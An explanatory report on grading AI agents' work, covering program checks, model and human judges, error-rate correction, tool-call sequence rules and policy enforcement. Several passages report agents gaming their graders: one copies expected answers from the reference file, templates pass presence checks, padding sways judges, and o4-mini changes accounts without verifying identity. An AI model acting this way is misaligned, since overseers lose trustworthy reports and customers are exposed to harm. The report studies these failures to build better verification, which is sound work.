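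The team also tested model judges. Its own production judge scored three identical copies of one output at 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175, whereas a program gave all three the same score. In another test, a judge gave only 0.5 to a financial memo known to be perfect. The software that prepared the memo for the judge had extracted the text and tables but not the charts. The judge gave credit for the charts anyway, while noting that it "cannot verify specific data from rendered text". Once a vision model processed the charts, the memo scored 0.98. With this improvement, the judge gave 0.35 to a memo whose chart showed a loss as a gain.

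Shi and colleagues also report that their programs agreed with the judge on 99.5% of the items the judge had passed. This suggests that the programs rarely fail work that should pass, but it doesn't show how often they produce false passes, because the figure excludes the items the judge had failed.

### Mutation testing

Corrupting a document to test its verifier is a form of mutation testing, in which software engineers plant small faults in a program and count how many its tests detect. *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (2026) traces the method to DeMillo and colleagues in 1978. To test a verifier for agent work, the tester can alter a figure in the file, delete a row or undo one database change, then check whether the score falls, as it should.

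The tester can also alter the verifier. *VerifierBench* (2026) removes a required check, or makes it accept everything, and looks for a test case on which the verdict changes. If no verdict changes, the test cases would not reveal the alteration. The benchmark kept only the 222 tasks whose test cases revealed every such alteration.

A checker can miss a planted error for several reasons. In an audit of agent test environments, *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) planted faults in the tools of a small practice domain. The checker missed 225 of the 229 faults that changed the tools' behaviour. No rule covered 119 of the missed faults. Another 86 were covered by a rule, but the test inputs never triggered them. The remaining 20 crashed the checker.

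Sometimes the altered work is still correct. Zhang and colleagues cut short or damaged correct solutions to tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents working at the command line. The official tests accepted 44 of the 133 altered results, but 34 of those still met every requirement. The other ten were false passes, so someone has to check each altered result that passes before counting it as a verifier error.

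### Testing checks when there is no reference answer

Scale AI had reference files for its tasks, but a company grading live requests doesn't have them. The corruption test still works without them. If a tester changes 78% to 92% in a brief, at most one of the figures can be right, so a verifier that gives both versions full marks has missed at least one error, even if nobody has looked up the correct figure. Scoring identical copies doesn't require reference files either.

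The memo result is harder to reproduce because the researchers had to know the memo was perfect to recognise 0.5 as an error. A company could instead reverse a bar in a chart and see whether the score falls. To find false fails, it would first need an experienced employee to approve a few briefs as known good work.

Some of the problems in Shi and colleagues' study came from the reference files. One agent opened the file of expected answers and copied them into its reports. In another task, most of the reward came from matching expected files, and the same figures earned credit in the spreadsheet, the report and the slides. The team now recomputes results from the submitted work, counts each repeated criterion once and uses the reference only as a secondary check. Recomputing works just as well without a reference. Checks that only test whether something exists are a risk with or without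 a reference, and the team found cases where a blank template or an unedited original file scored over 80%.

### When a check rejects good work

The main objection to program checks is that they reject valid solutions their authors didn't expect. Shi and colleagues cite a task where an agent must arrange a meeting by email and calendar. An agent that succeeds with a slightly different route or timing scores zero, the same as one that never tried. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), a study of office editing, describes a rule that required certain numbers and a literal Chinese phrase meaning "already excluded". The output contained the numbers but failed the rule because it lacked the exact phrase.

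The problem gets worse when an AI model writes the check without seeing a solution. On Terminal-Bench, the checks Veritas generated accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, although they rejected the empty run on 97% of tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that the official graders of several benchmarks were more often too lenient than too strict.

A precise check can enforce the wrong rule, as an airline example shows. A silver member books a basic economy ticket and asks to use the full free baggage allowance, which is one bag. Claude Code wrote the check without access to the airline's policy, relying on past basic economy bookings. None included a bag, so its check required zero bags and rejected a correct booking. When Claude Code could search a library of rules from other tasks, it found one linking the allowance to membership and correctly required one bag.

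Better instructions reduce such errors. Zhang and colleagues give the model nine principles, including checking outcomes rather than methods, using the loosest comparison that still separates right from wrong, and rejecting work that only appears complete. On τ²-bench, removing all nine reduced agreement with the official verdicts from a κ of 0.79 to 0.25, because the model wrote more checks and rejected more correct work.

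They also tell it to leave a requirement unchecked if the available evidence can't show whether it was met. For the customer brief, a program can check the licence figure and the list of changed fields. A program that tested whether the first paragraph prepares the manager, for example by searching for the word "recommend", would penalise good briefs that are worded differently.

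## Using AI models and human experts as judges

A model judge or a human expert has to assess whether the brief's first paragraph prepares the manager for the meeting. Both make mistakes, so a company that relies on either needs to know how often and in which direction.

### What a model judge receives and returns

A model judge is usually a general-purpose AI model with written grading instructions. It receives the task and the work and, depending on the design, a rubric, the source data and the trace. It returns a verdict in a fixed format that software can read. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), from the software company ServiceNow and several universities, tests such judges. Each judge is told to read the run from disk and look at at least one screenshot. It must then state whether the run succeeded, explain why in one to three sentences, rate its confidence and, for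 a failed run, name the type of mistake.

A judge's explanation of its verdict helps a human reviewer, but it may not reflect how the judge reached that verdict. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source toolkit for grading with rubrics, treats such explanations as after-the-fact rationalisations that do not replace human review.

A judge can only catch errors that its input reveals. If it sees only the finished brief, it cannot detect that the 92% should be 78%. In one experiment by Lù and colleagues, a judge given the instruction and only the last screenshot of each run scored 49%, while guessing would score 50%.

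### Five ways to set up a judge

In the simplest design, the judge gives each piece of work one overall score, say from 1 to 5. This is cheap, but the judge can miss a wrong figure when the work is well written, and models tend to give much of the work the same middling score.

A judge can instead give a verdict on each criterion. Autorubric sends each criterion to the judge in a separate call, so that the verdict on the writing doesn't affect the verdict on the figures. The judge may answer "cannot assess", and the user decides beforehand whether that criterion then fails, earns partial credit or drops out of the score. Dropping it seems risky for agent work, since an agent could raise its score by leaving out information the judge needs.

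In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two briefs and picks the better one or declares a tie. This suits qualities that are hard to rate on a scale, but it doesn't show whether either brief is good enough, since one can win even if both contain the 92%.

A panel combines the verdicts of several models, usually by majority vote. A judge with tools is itself an agent that can open files, run code and search a long trace for the steps that matter.

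| Design | What it returns | A suitable use for the customer brief |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | A number | Sorting many briefs quickly, to choose which ones a person reads first |
| Verdict per criterion | Met, not met or cannot assess, for each criterion | Whether the brief gives the status of every open support case |
| Pairwise comparison | The better of two briefs, or a tie | Which opening paragraph prepares the manager better |
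| Panel | Several models' votes | Whether the recommendation is reasonable, with split votes going to a person |
| Judge with tools | A verdict based on files and data it has opened | Whether the customer's complaints in the brief match the emails |

A program should still check the licence figure, because Scale AI found that a model judge can give different scores to identical copies of a file.

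Testers often combine these designs. In *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the testing company Artificial Analysis describes a test of long office projects that ranks models through pairwise comparisons of rubric-graded success, analytical quality and presentation. One of the company's coding tests grades work with both programs and a model judge that uses a rubric, and gives zero to any work that fails a blocking check.

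### Accuracy on individual criteria

Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini-3-Flash as a judge on 819 decisions about whether a student's chemistry answer met a criterion. It matched the human graders on 78.0% of them, and on 80.7% when given five graded examples. The examples corrected 54 decisions but introduced 32 new errors. An older and far smaller model that other researchers had trained for this grading task reached 86.8%, so a company with thousands of graded briefs might benefit from training its own judge.

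The same judge then graded 100 invented chatbot conversations. It matched the reference label for factual accuracy 87% of the time. On matters of degree, such as helpfulness, it chose the exact level only 38–58% of the time, but was within one level 85–93% of the time. Overall, it was too generous. An error of one level is serious on a short scale such as fail, partial and full, where it can mean grading a partly useful opening paragraph as fully useful.

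The choice of judge can also affect whether a difference between agents is statistically significant. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-3-Flash grade reports from three AI research agents on 931 criteria. The judges agreed 78.5% of the time (κ = 0.53). They disagreed on 28% of the criteria that called for critical analysis, about twice the rate for criteria about listing items or going into depth. Both judges ranked the agents in the same order, but the gap between the top two was statistically significant only when Claude was the judge.

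### Accuracy on long computer tasks

AgentHorizon is the more demanding test for agent work because the evidence is scattered across a long run. Lù and colleagues hired people to record themselves doing computer tasks. The tasks usually involved two applications and took a median of 121 steps. Each person wrote two closely related instructions and recorded a run for each.

Swapping the instructions produces failed runs that look complete. In one, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows someone drawing a pentagon, then recolouring and exporting it as requested. After review, the test had 523 successful runs and 850 failed ones. A judge can't do well on it just by checking whether the work looks complete. When Qwen 3.6 27B wasn't shown the instructions, it called 98.9% of the runs successful, whether or not the instructions had been swapped.

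The table shows results on the 528 hardest items, in percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the first two columns, so a judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%. A judge without tools receives the whole run at once, with the screenshots reduced in size.

| Judge | Good runs accepted | Bad runs rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with tools | 71.8 | 90.0 | 80.9 |
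| GPT-5.5 without tools | 56.4 | 80.7 | 68.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with tools | 76.7 | 75.4 | 76.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B with tools | 75.3 | 65.4 | 70.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B without tools | 93.8 | 61.5 | 77.6 |

GPT-5.5 with tools and Qwen without them are about three points apart in balanced accuracy, but they tend to make opposite mistakes. GPT-5.5 fails 28% of good runs and passes 10% of bad ones, while Qwen fails 6% of good runs and passes 38% of bad ones. A company that wants to keep bad briefs away from managers would prefer GPT-5.5, but people would have to spend time checking the good briefs it rejects.

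With tools, GPT-5.5 scored 12 points higher as a judge and Qwen scored 7 points lower. Lù and colleagues can't say why, because the whole harness changed along with the tools. The harness clearly matters, since Qwen scored 71.6% in OpenAI's Codex and 51.2% in another harness, OpenHands, with the same prompt. A judge's score, like an agent's, therefore depends on both the model and the harness.

Every judge had trouble with side effects. Claude Opus 4.7 passed a run that had wrongly sent a project update to an all-staff channel. Even GPT-5.5 with tools labelled only 24% of side-effect cases correctly, although this figure doesn't count runs it rejected under a different label.

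The hard set overstates how often judges err on ordinary work because Lù and colleagues built it from items that three other models often got wrong. GPT-5.5 with tools scored 92.6% on the easier items. The failures are also near misses by people, with none of the loops and crashes that agents produce. OpenAI has since released stronger models. GPT-5.5 opened about 12 screenshots per run and cost only $0.40, while human review of each recording took about three hours.

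### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that a panel of nine frontier AI judges provides only about as much information as two independent judges. Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite this finding in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors.

Kohli gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In the main one, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The majority answer among 100 people counts as correct. Kohli then measured how strongly the judges' errors coincided and applied a formula from survey sampling:

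effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

Nine judges count as nine independent votes if the correlation between them is 0, and as one if it is 1. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391, so nine judges count as about 2.2 votes (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391)).

On one dataset, the majority vote of a nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On the other two datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although nobody could have identified that judge without the correct answers. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If judges of the same accuracy made independent errors, they would be wrong on about 0.02% of the items on which they all agreed.

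Using judges from different companies hardly reduced the correlation between their errors, which averaged 0.39 for models from different companies and about 0.44 for models from the same company. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

These are short classification items, people also disagree on many of them, and several of the models are now old. But Kohli also found about two effective votes when the same judges compared pairs of chatbot answers, so the problem isn't limited to classification. Nobody has measured the number of effective votes on long office tasks.

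For the customer brief, nine models that read the same text could all accept the 92% figure because it looks plausible. Querying the licence table once would be a better check than adding eight judges. Disagreement within a panel still helps identify less reliable verdicts. Kohli's panel was right on 91% of items when it was unanimous but only 63% when it was split, so a company could send split verdicts to a person and spot-check the unanimous ones.

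### Length, order and family

Model judges are poor at detecting when a text is too long. In Rao and Callison-Burch's chatbot test, Gemini-3-Flash identified 70% of the answers that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. A program should therefore check length requirements, such as a manager's request for two pages.

The order in which answers are shown affects comparisons. All nine of Kohli's judges leaned towards the answer shown first, even though their instructions warned against this. The usual remedy is to run each comparison twice with the answers swapped, and to count a changed verdict as a tie. Autorubric applies the same idea to rating scales by shuffling the options.

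Judges may also favour work from their own model family. Lù and colleagues cite earlier research on "preference leakage", in which judges were biased towards models related to them through training. This bias doesn't always appear. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison of research agents, Google's agent led OpenAI's by 4 points under the Gemini judge and by 7 points under Claude, whereas family bias would predict a larger lead under Gemini. Choosing a judge from a different family than the agent is still a simple precaution, but it doesn't make the judge independent.

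### Human experts disagree too

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, relied on human judges. Professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, and these tasks took an average of seven hours to complete. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared unlabeled files from a model and a colleague. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

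The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an automated grader trained by OpenAI agreed with them 66% of the time. The grader wasn't necessarily wrong when it disagreed with an expert, because on many of those tasks a second expert would have disagreed with the first too. The 66% figure also doesn't show that the grader is nearly as good as an expert, since a polished layout can sway them both.

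The comparisons weren't perfectly blind either. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes named itself. A grader with opinions about AI writing could have guessed the author.

Human reviewers had trouble judging even recordings made by people. In AgentHorizon, reviewers discarded 327 of the 850 recordings meant to show a person completing the task correctly, because they couldn't resolve their doubts about whether the person had.

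*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a later study, replaced the experts with a cheap model judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It gave the judge the rubric and source evidence for GDPval tasks, and alternated the position of the candidates. The judge agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (72%), but with so few comparisons, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%. On AgentHorizon's hard items, the same model with tools scored 52%, barely better than guessing. Good agreement with experts on finished documents is evidently a poor guide to how well a judge reads long runs.

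Models have improved a great deal on GDPval. In the original study, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, beat or tied the professional's work in 47.6% of comparisons. By April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* listed 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. In October 2026, the news site EconoTimes reported that OpenAI gave no GDPval result for its later model, GPT-6 Astra.

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* covers newer models on the same tasks, but it rates them against one another, so the ratings don't show how any model compares with a professional. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest rating at 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so the three are effectively tied.

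A GDPval win shows only that a grader preferred the model's files to one professional's, on a task with its full context written out. The sales manager needs to know whether the brief is fit to use, and a comparison can't establish that, because two briefs can tie while both are unusable.

### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose an agent produces good work on 60% of its runs. At the error rates AgentHorizon measured, GPT-5.5 with tools would pass 47% of the runs and Qwen without tools would pass 72%. If a company knows its judge's error rates, it can calculate the true rate from the judge's pass rate.

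To find the error rates, experts label a random sample of runs as good or bad without seeing the judge's verdicts. The false-pass rate is the share of bad runs that the judge passed, and the false-fail rate is the share of good runs that it failed. The judge's overall pass rate combines the good runs it passes with the bad runs it passes:

observed rate = true rate × (1 − false-fail rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-pass rate

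Gupta and Joshi use an equivalent equation to describe noisy rewards. Solving it for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-pass rate) ÷ (1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate)

If a judge passes 65% of all runs, including 20% of the bad ones, and fails 5% of the good ones, the true success rate is (0.65 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20 − 0.05), or 60%. In 100 runs, the judge would pass 57 of the 60 good ones and 8 of the 40 bad ones, for a total of 65.

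The false-pass rate in this formula is the share of bad runs that the judge passed, which is 8 out of 40, or 20%. It is easy to confuse with the share of passed runs that are bad, which is 8 out of 65, or 12%. The 12% is useful, but a company that labels only the runs its judge passed can calculate that figure and neither of the two error rates it needs.

The correction assumes that the experts' labels are right. GDPval shows how often experts differ, so two people should label each run and settle their disagreements. The correction also assumes that the labelled runs resemble the ones the company wants to measure, and that the two error rates add up to less than 100%. At exactly 100%, the judge passes good and bad runs equally often, so its verdicts carry no information about which runs are good.

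The sample must also be large enough. If experts label 100 runs and the judge passes 8 of the 40 bad ones, the 95% confidence interval for the false-pass rate runs from about 10% to 35%. The corrected rate could then be anywhere from 50% to 65%, even if the other numbers are exact. The formula also corrects only the average, so it can't be used to identify which 8 of the 65 passing briefs are bad.

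The correction stops working when the agent changes, because the judge's error rates depend on the kind of mistakes the agent makes. For example, a new version of the agent might still succeed on 60% of runs, but its bad briefs might contain plausible wrong figures instead of missing sections. If the judge's false-pass rate then rises from 20% to 40%, it passes 73% of runs. With the old error rates, the formula estimates a 71% success rate, so the company would report an 11-point improvement that didn't happen.

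A judge's error rates can shift widely between agents and between tasks. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. It also wrongly rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest questions and under 1% of those to the easiest, so a change in the mix of tasks can invalidate a correction for the judge's errors even if the agent stays the same. Adding text that does nothing to improve the work can also sometimes get a judge to pass it. Training an agent against a judge makes these problems worse, because the agent changes in response to the judge's errors.

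The remedy is for experts to label a fresh sample from each new version of the agent and each new type of task. If each label takes an hour, as a GDPval comparison does, 100 labels take one expert two and a half working weeks, so a company that updates its agent every month will be tempted to reuse the old error rates.

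## Checking the sequence of tool calls

Suppose the agent writes the customer brief again and this time gives licence usage correctly, as 78%. It may have calculated the figure from the licence table, or copied it from a three-month-old email that is still correct. The brief is the same either way, so a grader needs the trace to tell the two runs apart. The difference matters to the manager because copying from old emails will give a wrong figure for any customer whose usage has since changed.

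A grader can compare the trace with a model sequence of tool calls, test it against rules, or score each step.

### Matching a model sequence

The simplest approach is to record one good run and score new runs by how closely their calls match it. *AuditKIT* (2026), an evaluation toolkit, pairs the calls in a run with those in the recorded sequence. Precision is the share of the run's calls that have a match, and recall is the share of the recorded calls that the run made. If the recorded sequence has five calls and the agent makes all five plus a sixth to look up the support cases, recall is 100% but precision drops to 83%, even if the extra lookup improves the brief.

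Requiring the same order is even stricter. An agent can look up licences, emails and support cases in six different orders and get the same data, so a test that requires the recorded order fails five of them. *EnvFactory* (2026), which builds practice environments for agents, notes this problem and adds that settings such as a limit on the number of results can also differ between equally valid runs. Its reward still includes a score for matching the sequence, but also checks the final database and penalises unnecessary length.

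Testers can also store several good routes. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) merges at least five successful runs of each coding task into one map of known routes. This tolerates more variation, but an agent can still lose points for using a new method that isn't on the map.

Matching also lets bad work pass. The agent that wrote 92% may have made every call in the model sequence and then misread the rows. *AuditKIT* warns that a list of calls doesn't show that the agent used the results.

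### AgentLTL: rules about order and content

A rule can require one thing about the run and leave the rest open. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, published in July, introduce a language for such rules based on linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. "Read the customer record before changing it" becomes:

Before(read_record, update_record)

A program marks this true if the first read comes before the first update. The rule has two weaknesses. It fails a run that never updates anything, which is wrong if the agent was right to refuse the request. It also passes a run that reads one customer's record and then changes another's. The language has the symbols for a more careful version:

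∀x ∈ changed customers: (¬update(x)) W read(x)

In words, for every customer x whose record the agent changed, the agent did not update that record until it had read it. ∀ means "for every", ¬ means "not", and W means "until", but also allows the second event never to happen.

Each rule has a weight, and the score for a trace is

compliance = 1 − (weight of violated rules ÷ total weight of all rules)

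Suppose the agent makes four calls: it updates the next-step field for customer 41, reads that customer's record, reads the customer's licence rows, then saves the brief. Three rules apply, each with the weight Elkoussy and Perez give its type.

| Rule | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the record before changing it | 3 | Violated |
| The licence lookup names the customer in the request | 1.5 | Satisfied |
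| The agent updates the record exactly once | 3 | Satisfied |

The compliance score is 1 − 3 ÷ 7.5, or 0.60. If the agent swapped its first two calls, it would score 1, even with 92% in the brief, because none of these rules concerns the figure.

The harness can also apply the same rules at runtime by testing each proposed call before executing it, so it could stop the premature update. It can't enforce a rule that something must eventually happen, such as saving the brief, until the run ends. When Elkoussy and Perez tested runtime enforcement with seven models, blocking a call with a warning raised average compliance for five. A stricter version, which ended the run after repeated violations, was the worst setting for four of the seven because the agents lost the chance to recover.

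### Training on the compliance score

Elkoussy and Perez also trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO on 300 tasks. The tools had names like "tool_a" and did fixed arithmetic on whole numbers. Each prompt described a procedure, such as a fixed sequence of calls or one that branched based on an earlier result. A program carried out the procedure to produce a correct trace and derived the rules from it. Compliance with the rules counted for half of the reward, and the correct answer and closeness to the correct trace for a quarter each.

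| Test tasks | Accuracy before → after | Compliance before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns not used in training (39 tasks) | 7.7% → 46.2% | 62.8% → 80.3% |
| Unfamiliar tool names (39 tasks) | 23.1% → 61.5% | 64.7% → 77.2% |
| Full benchmark (360 tasks) | 13.4% → 57.2% | 56.2% → 77.5% |

On the 39 tasks with unseen patterns, accuracy rose by 38.5 points, from 3 correct answers to 18, and compliance rose by 17.5 points. On the full benchmark, the average number of tool calls fell from about 50 to 9, because the untrained model had kept cycling through the tools without making progress.

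The gains are large, but the reward combined three signals, so the results don't show how much the rules contributed. The experiment also covers only one model and synthetic tools. A company has no correct trace for a live request, so its experts would have to write the rules themselves.

Deriving rules from a single correct trace also brings back the problem with matching. Before any training or blocking, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94.4% of the benchmark tasks correctly but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the full order of calls. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that many such violations are shortcuts, such as making calls in parallel that the procedure lists in sequence. These tools change nothing and always return the same output for the same input, so running independent calls together can't affect the answer. The closeness part of the reward is even harsher. It equals e^(−distance), and each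 extra call adds 1 to the distance, so a single harmless lookup cuts it from 1 to about 0.37.

### How serious are the violations?

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) checks for broken rules in customer service runs from τ²-bench, which normally grades only the result. Its tool, AgentPex, uses GPT-5 mini to extract rules from the agent's instructions and judge each trace against them. AgentPex found at least one broken rule in 48 (83%) of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect benchmark score.

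Most of the violations were minor. In 449 of the 723 violations (62%) across all of Claude's runs, the agent sent text to the customer in the same message as a tool call, which the instructions forbid. In one run, a customer asks the agent to cancel two flight reservations. The agent replies that it will go ahead and makes the cancellations in the same message, which does the customer no harm. This would matter if the text announced success before the tool had returned its result. Sharma and colleagues don't report how many of the 48 runs would still have a violation without this rule, so we can't tell much from the 83% figure about how many runs were badly done.

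Other violations are harder to dismiss. Claude skipped a required calculator 11 times, although the sum in the example given ($248 + $259 = $507) is correct. It failed 30 times to check its work after making a change, which matters if a tool can fail silently. In the flight example, however, that requirement came from GPT-5 mini's predicted plan for the task, so the grader was again comparing the run with one expected sequence.

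o4-mini committed the worst violations, changing accounts seven times without verifying the customer's identity. The other two models never did this in the sample. All three had similar success rates, between 37.5% and 41.4%, so a company that looked only at results would have missed the difference. Some researchers call a good result reached by breaking the rules "corrupt success".

AgentPex grades violations by severity, but an agent can lose points twice for one mistake that breaks two overlapping rules. Human reviewers agreed with all 13 flagged violations they checked, but this was a small sample from one domain. The traces also did not reliably show whether the task had succeeded. At the threshold the researchers highlight, the score for following output rules flagged only 48% of the runs that failed the benchmark.

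### Rewarding and penalising steps

In training, step scores can separate the good steps of a run from the bad ones. They also provide a training signal for GRPO when every run in a group ends in the same result.

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, subtract a penalty when a program detects a bad action. Suppose four attempts at the brief all fail and get a reward of 0. If two of them changed the customer's record without reading it and lose 0.5 each, the group's average is −0.25 and its standard deviation is 0.25. The careful runs then have an advantage of +1 and the careless ones −1, so the model can learn something before it has produced a single good brief. (Li and Shi's actual method applies the penalty to the offending action and scales it separately from the result.)

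In simulated administration and customer service tasks, models rewarded only for results learned to solve the tasks but broke rules such as "read before you mutate" in nearly every run. Penalizing violations nearly eliminated them and kept success high. On Terminal-Bench, harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per run. The small model completed only about a tenth of those tasks with or without the penalties, so this result is weak evidence of how penalties affect competent agents.

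Penalties alone fail badly because an agent can avoid all of them by doing nothing. In Li and Shi's test without a result reward, task success fell to zero every time. Their full method keeps the result reward, rewards the correct action as well as penalising the wrong one, and starts from a few demonstrations of compliant behaviour. They also advise against penalising a lack of progress, since the easiest way for an agent to avoid unproductive steps is to take none.

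Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, a November paper, reward good steps instead. Programs check what the agent produces along the way, such as whether quoted evidence appears in the source or whether an equation is correct. The verifier is a separate module that returns a score for each step, so developers can replace it without changing the training method. The reward for a step is

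step reward = w × result score (last step only) + (1 − w) × score of the checks on this step

The weight w is between 0 and 1. Suppose w is 0.5 and two runs both end in a wrong answer. If their checks add up to 0.6 and 0.2, their total rewards are 0.30 and 0.10. Training uses only the result for the first 50 updates, then draws w at random for each group of runs.

The table shows accuracy on HotpotQA, a test of questions that require evidence from several documents, for the small model Qwen3.5-4B.

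| Reward used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 46.78% |
| Steps only, checked against known evidence | 47.27% |
| Result only | 57.73% |
| Result, plus steps scored by a model judge | 58.28% |
| Result, plus steps checked by programs | 60.18% |
| Result, plus steps checked against known evidence | 61.40% |

Rewarding the steps alone barely improved the answers, even when the grader knew which evidence was correct. Adding program checks to the result reward raised scores by about 2.5 points. Despite its title, the paper acknowledges that it used short interactions and public benchmarks. Such checks could cover a calculation in the customer brief, but hardly the choice of what to recommend.

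Some failures contain no bad step to penalise. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that agents often fail because they skip actions or have too little evidence, whereas a failed mathematical derivation usually has a wrong step. An agent that never opens the licence table may do nothing visibly wrong until it writes the figure. A trained model could score such omissions, but *VeriGate* (2026) warns that these models can be biased and open to reward hacking.

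### Prefix Executability: finding the first invalid call

Programs can reliably detect tool calls that could not run. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, Oracle, October 2026) checks whether each call's tool exists, its inputs are valid, and the data and conditions it needs are in place. A prefix, meaning the run up to a given call, is executable if every call in it could run. The check needs no reference sequence because any valid order gets full credit.

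In one example, a user wants to remove a contact. The agent first supplies the contact's phone number, and the tool rejects the call because it needs the contact's stored identifier. The agent then searches for the contact, finds the identifier and removes the contact. The result is correct, but the first error is at call 1, so the run doesn't count as fully executable.

An agent's success rate can be much higher than the share of its runs that are fully executable. GPT-5.4, following an unchecked plan, succeeded on 94% of 200 multi-step tasks, but only 47% of its runs were fully executable. When a model checked the plan first, both figures were 94%. When Llama-4 Maverick followed an unchecked plan, 138 of its 148 successful runs included an invalid call. Checking plans gave no consistent benefit on τ³-bench's airline and retail tasks, possibly because a customer's replies can make a plan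 out of date.

An invalid call that changes nothing, like the one in the contact example, wastes only a little time. An invalid call matters more if earlier calls have already sent a payment, or if each attempt costs money. Executability doesn't imply correctness, because an agent can make only valid calls and still write the incorrect figure of 92%. Rezaeian and colleagues used executability to evaluate agents, not to train them. Using it as a reward could teach an agent to avoid any call that might fail, including useful ones.

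### Should graders judge the result or the process?

Anthropic argues for grading what the agent produced. Its engineers found that tests requiring a fixed sequence of calls were too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not expect. In one τ²-bench task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written but, in Anthropic's view, gave the customer a better solution, though the airline might disagree. Anthropic still accepts that some steps matter, since its sample grader for a refund requires the agent to verify the customer's identity.

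Agents can succeed by luck, which is one argument for grading the process. Sahoo and colleagues classified 10.7% of 1,136 successful coding runs as "Lucky Passes" because of features such as blind retries or missing verification. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% depending on the model. The label depends on a cutoff they chose, and an agent that succeeds in a messy way won't necessarily fail next time. Running the agent several times on the same task tests for luck more directly, without prescribing how the agent should do the work.

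But repeated runs can't expose a risk that the test never triggers. If every simulated customer is honest, an agent that skips identity checks can succeed every time. This is a stronger reason to grade the process. It applies far more to the seven checks that o4-mini skipped than to the 449 messages that combined text with a tool call.

Sparse feedback is a separate reason to check the sequence of tool calls, and it applies only to training. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) uses a process score only to rank failed runs by how close they came to success, which leaves the model free to succeed in unexpected ways. But this score would not discourage an agent from skipping an identity check in a successful run, unless success required the check.

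The evidence favours basing most of the grade on the result and adding process rules only where the company would object to a violation even if the result were right. For the customer brief, this justifies requiring the agent to read the record before changing it, but not requiring a particular order of lookups. The manager would also object to a usage figure copied from an old email, even if the figure were correct, so the agent should have to consult current licence data before stating one. Any route to the data should satisfy that rule, since a saved report or a direct query may return the same rows.

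## Checking compliance with company policy

Companies write their policies for employees, who know roughly what the terms mean and can ask when they don't. A verifier can only check conditions that are testable on tool calls and records, so someone has to add the detail that the policy leaves out.

Suppose the software company in the example has the rule "discounts above 10% need a manager's approval", and the agent that writes customer briefs can now also send quotes.

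### Turning one rule into a condition

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that translates a written policy into conditions that a program tests before each tool call. The policy becomes two kinds of rule: forbidden rules, which block a call while their condition is true, and precondition rules, which block a call until their condition is true. If a fact needed to test the condition is missing, a forbidden rule allows the call and a precondition rule blocks it, so a precondition rule is safer for approvals.

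For the discount rule, the check could run like this whenever the agent calls a tool that creates, changes or sends a quote:

1. Look up the list price in the product catalogue.
2. Calculate the discount as 1 − (quoted price ÷ list price).
3. If the discount is 10% or less, allow the call.
4. Otherwise, look for an approval that names this quote, covers a discount at least this large, comes from a manager and predates the call.
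5. If there is no such approval, block the call. If the quote has already gone out, record a violation.

An AgentLTL-style ordering rule would cover only the last part of step 4. The source of the facts matters too. Yu and colleagues accept facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent can't satisfy the check by writing that the manager agreed. Their system also requires a new confirmation for each attempt.

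### What the sentence leaves open

The five steps already contain guesses about what the company meant. These questions need an answer from someone with the authority to give it:

| Open question | Example | Who should settle it |
|---|---|---|
| What is a discount? | Two free months on top of a twelve-month contract, which cut the monthly price by 14% | The owner of the pricing policy, such as the head of sales |
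| Do discounts add up? | Two successive discounts of 8%, which together come to 15% | The owner of the pricing policy, with the finance team |
| What is a manager's approval? | A sales manager asks the agent for a 15% discount, and nobody else approves it | The owner of the pricing policy |
| Are there exceptions? | The customer's contract already promises 12% off on renewal | The legal team |
| Which rule wins in a conflict? | Another policy tells sales staff to match competitors' prices | An executive with authority over both policies |
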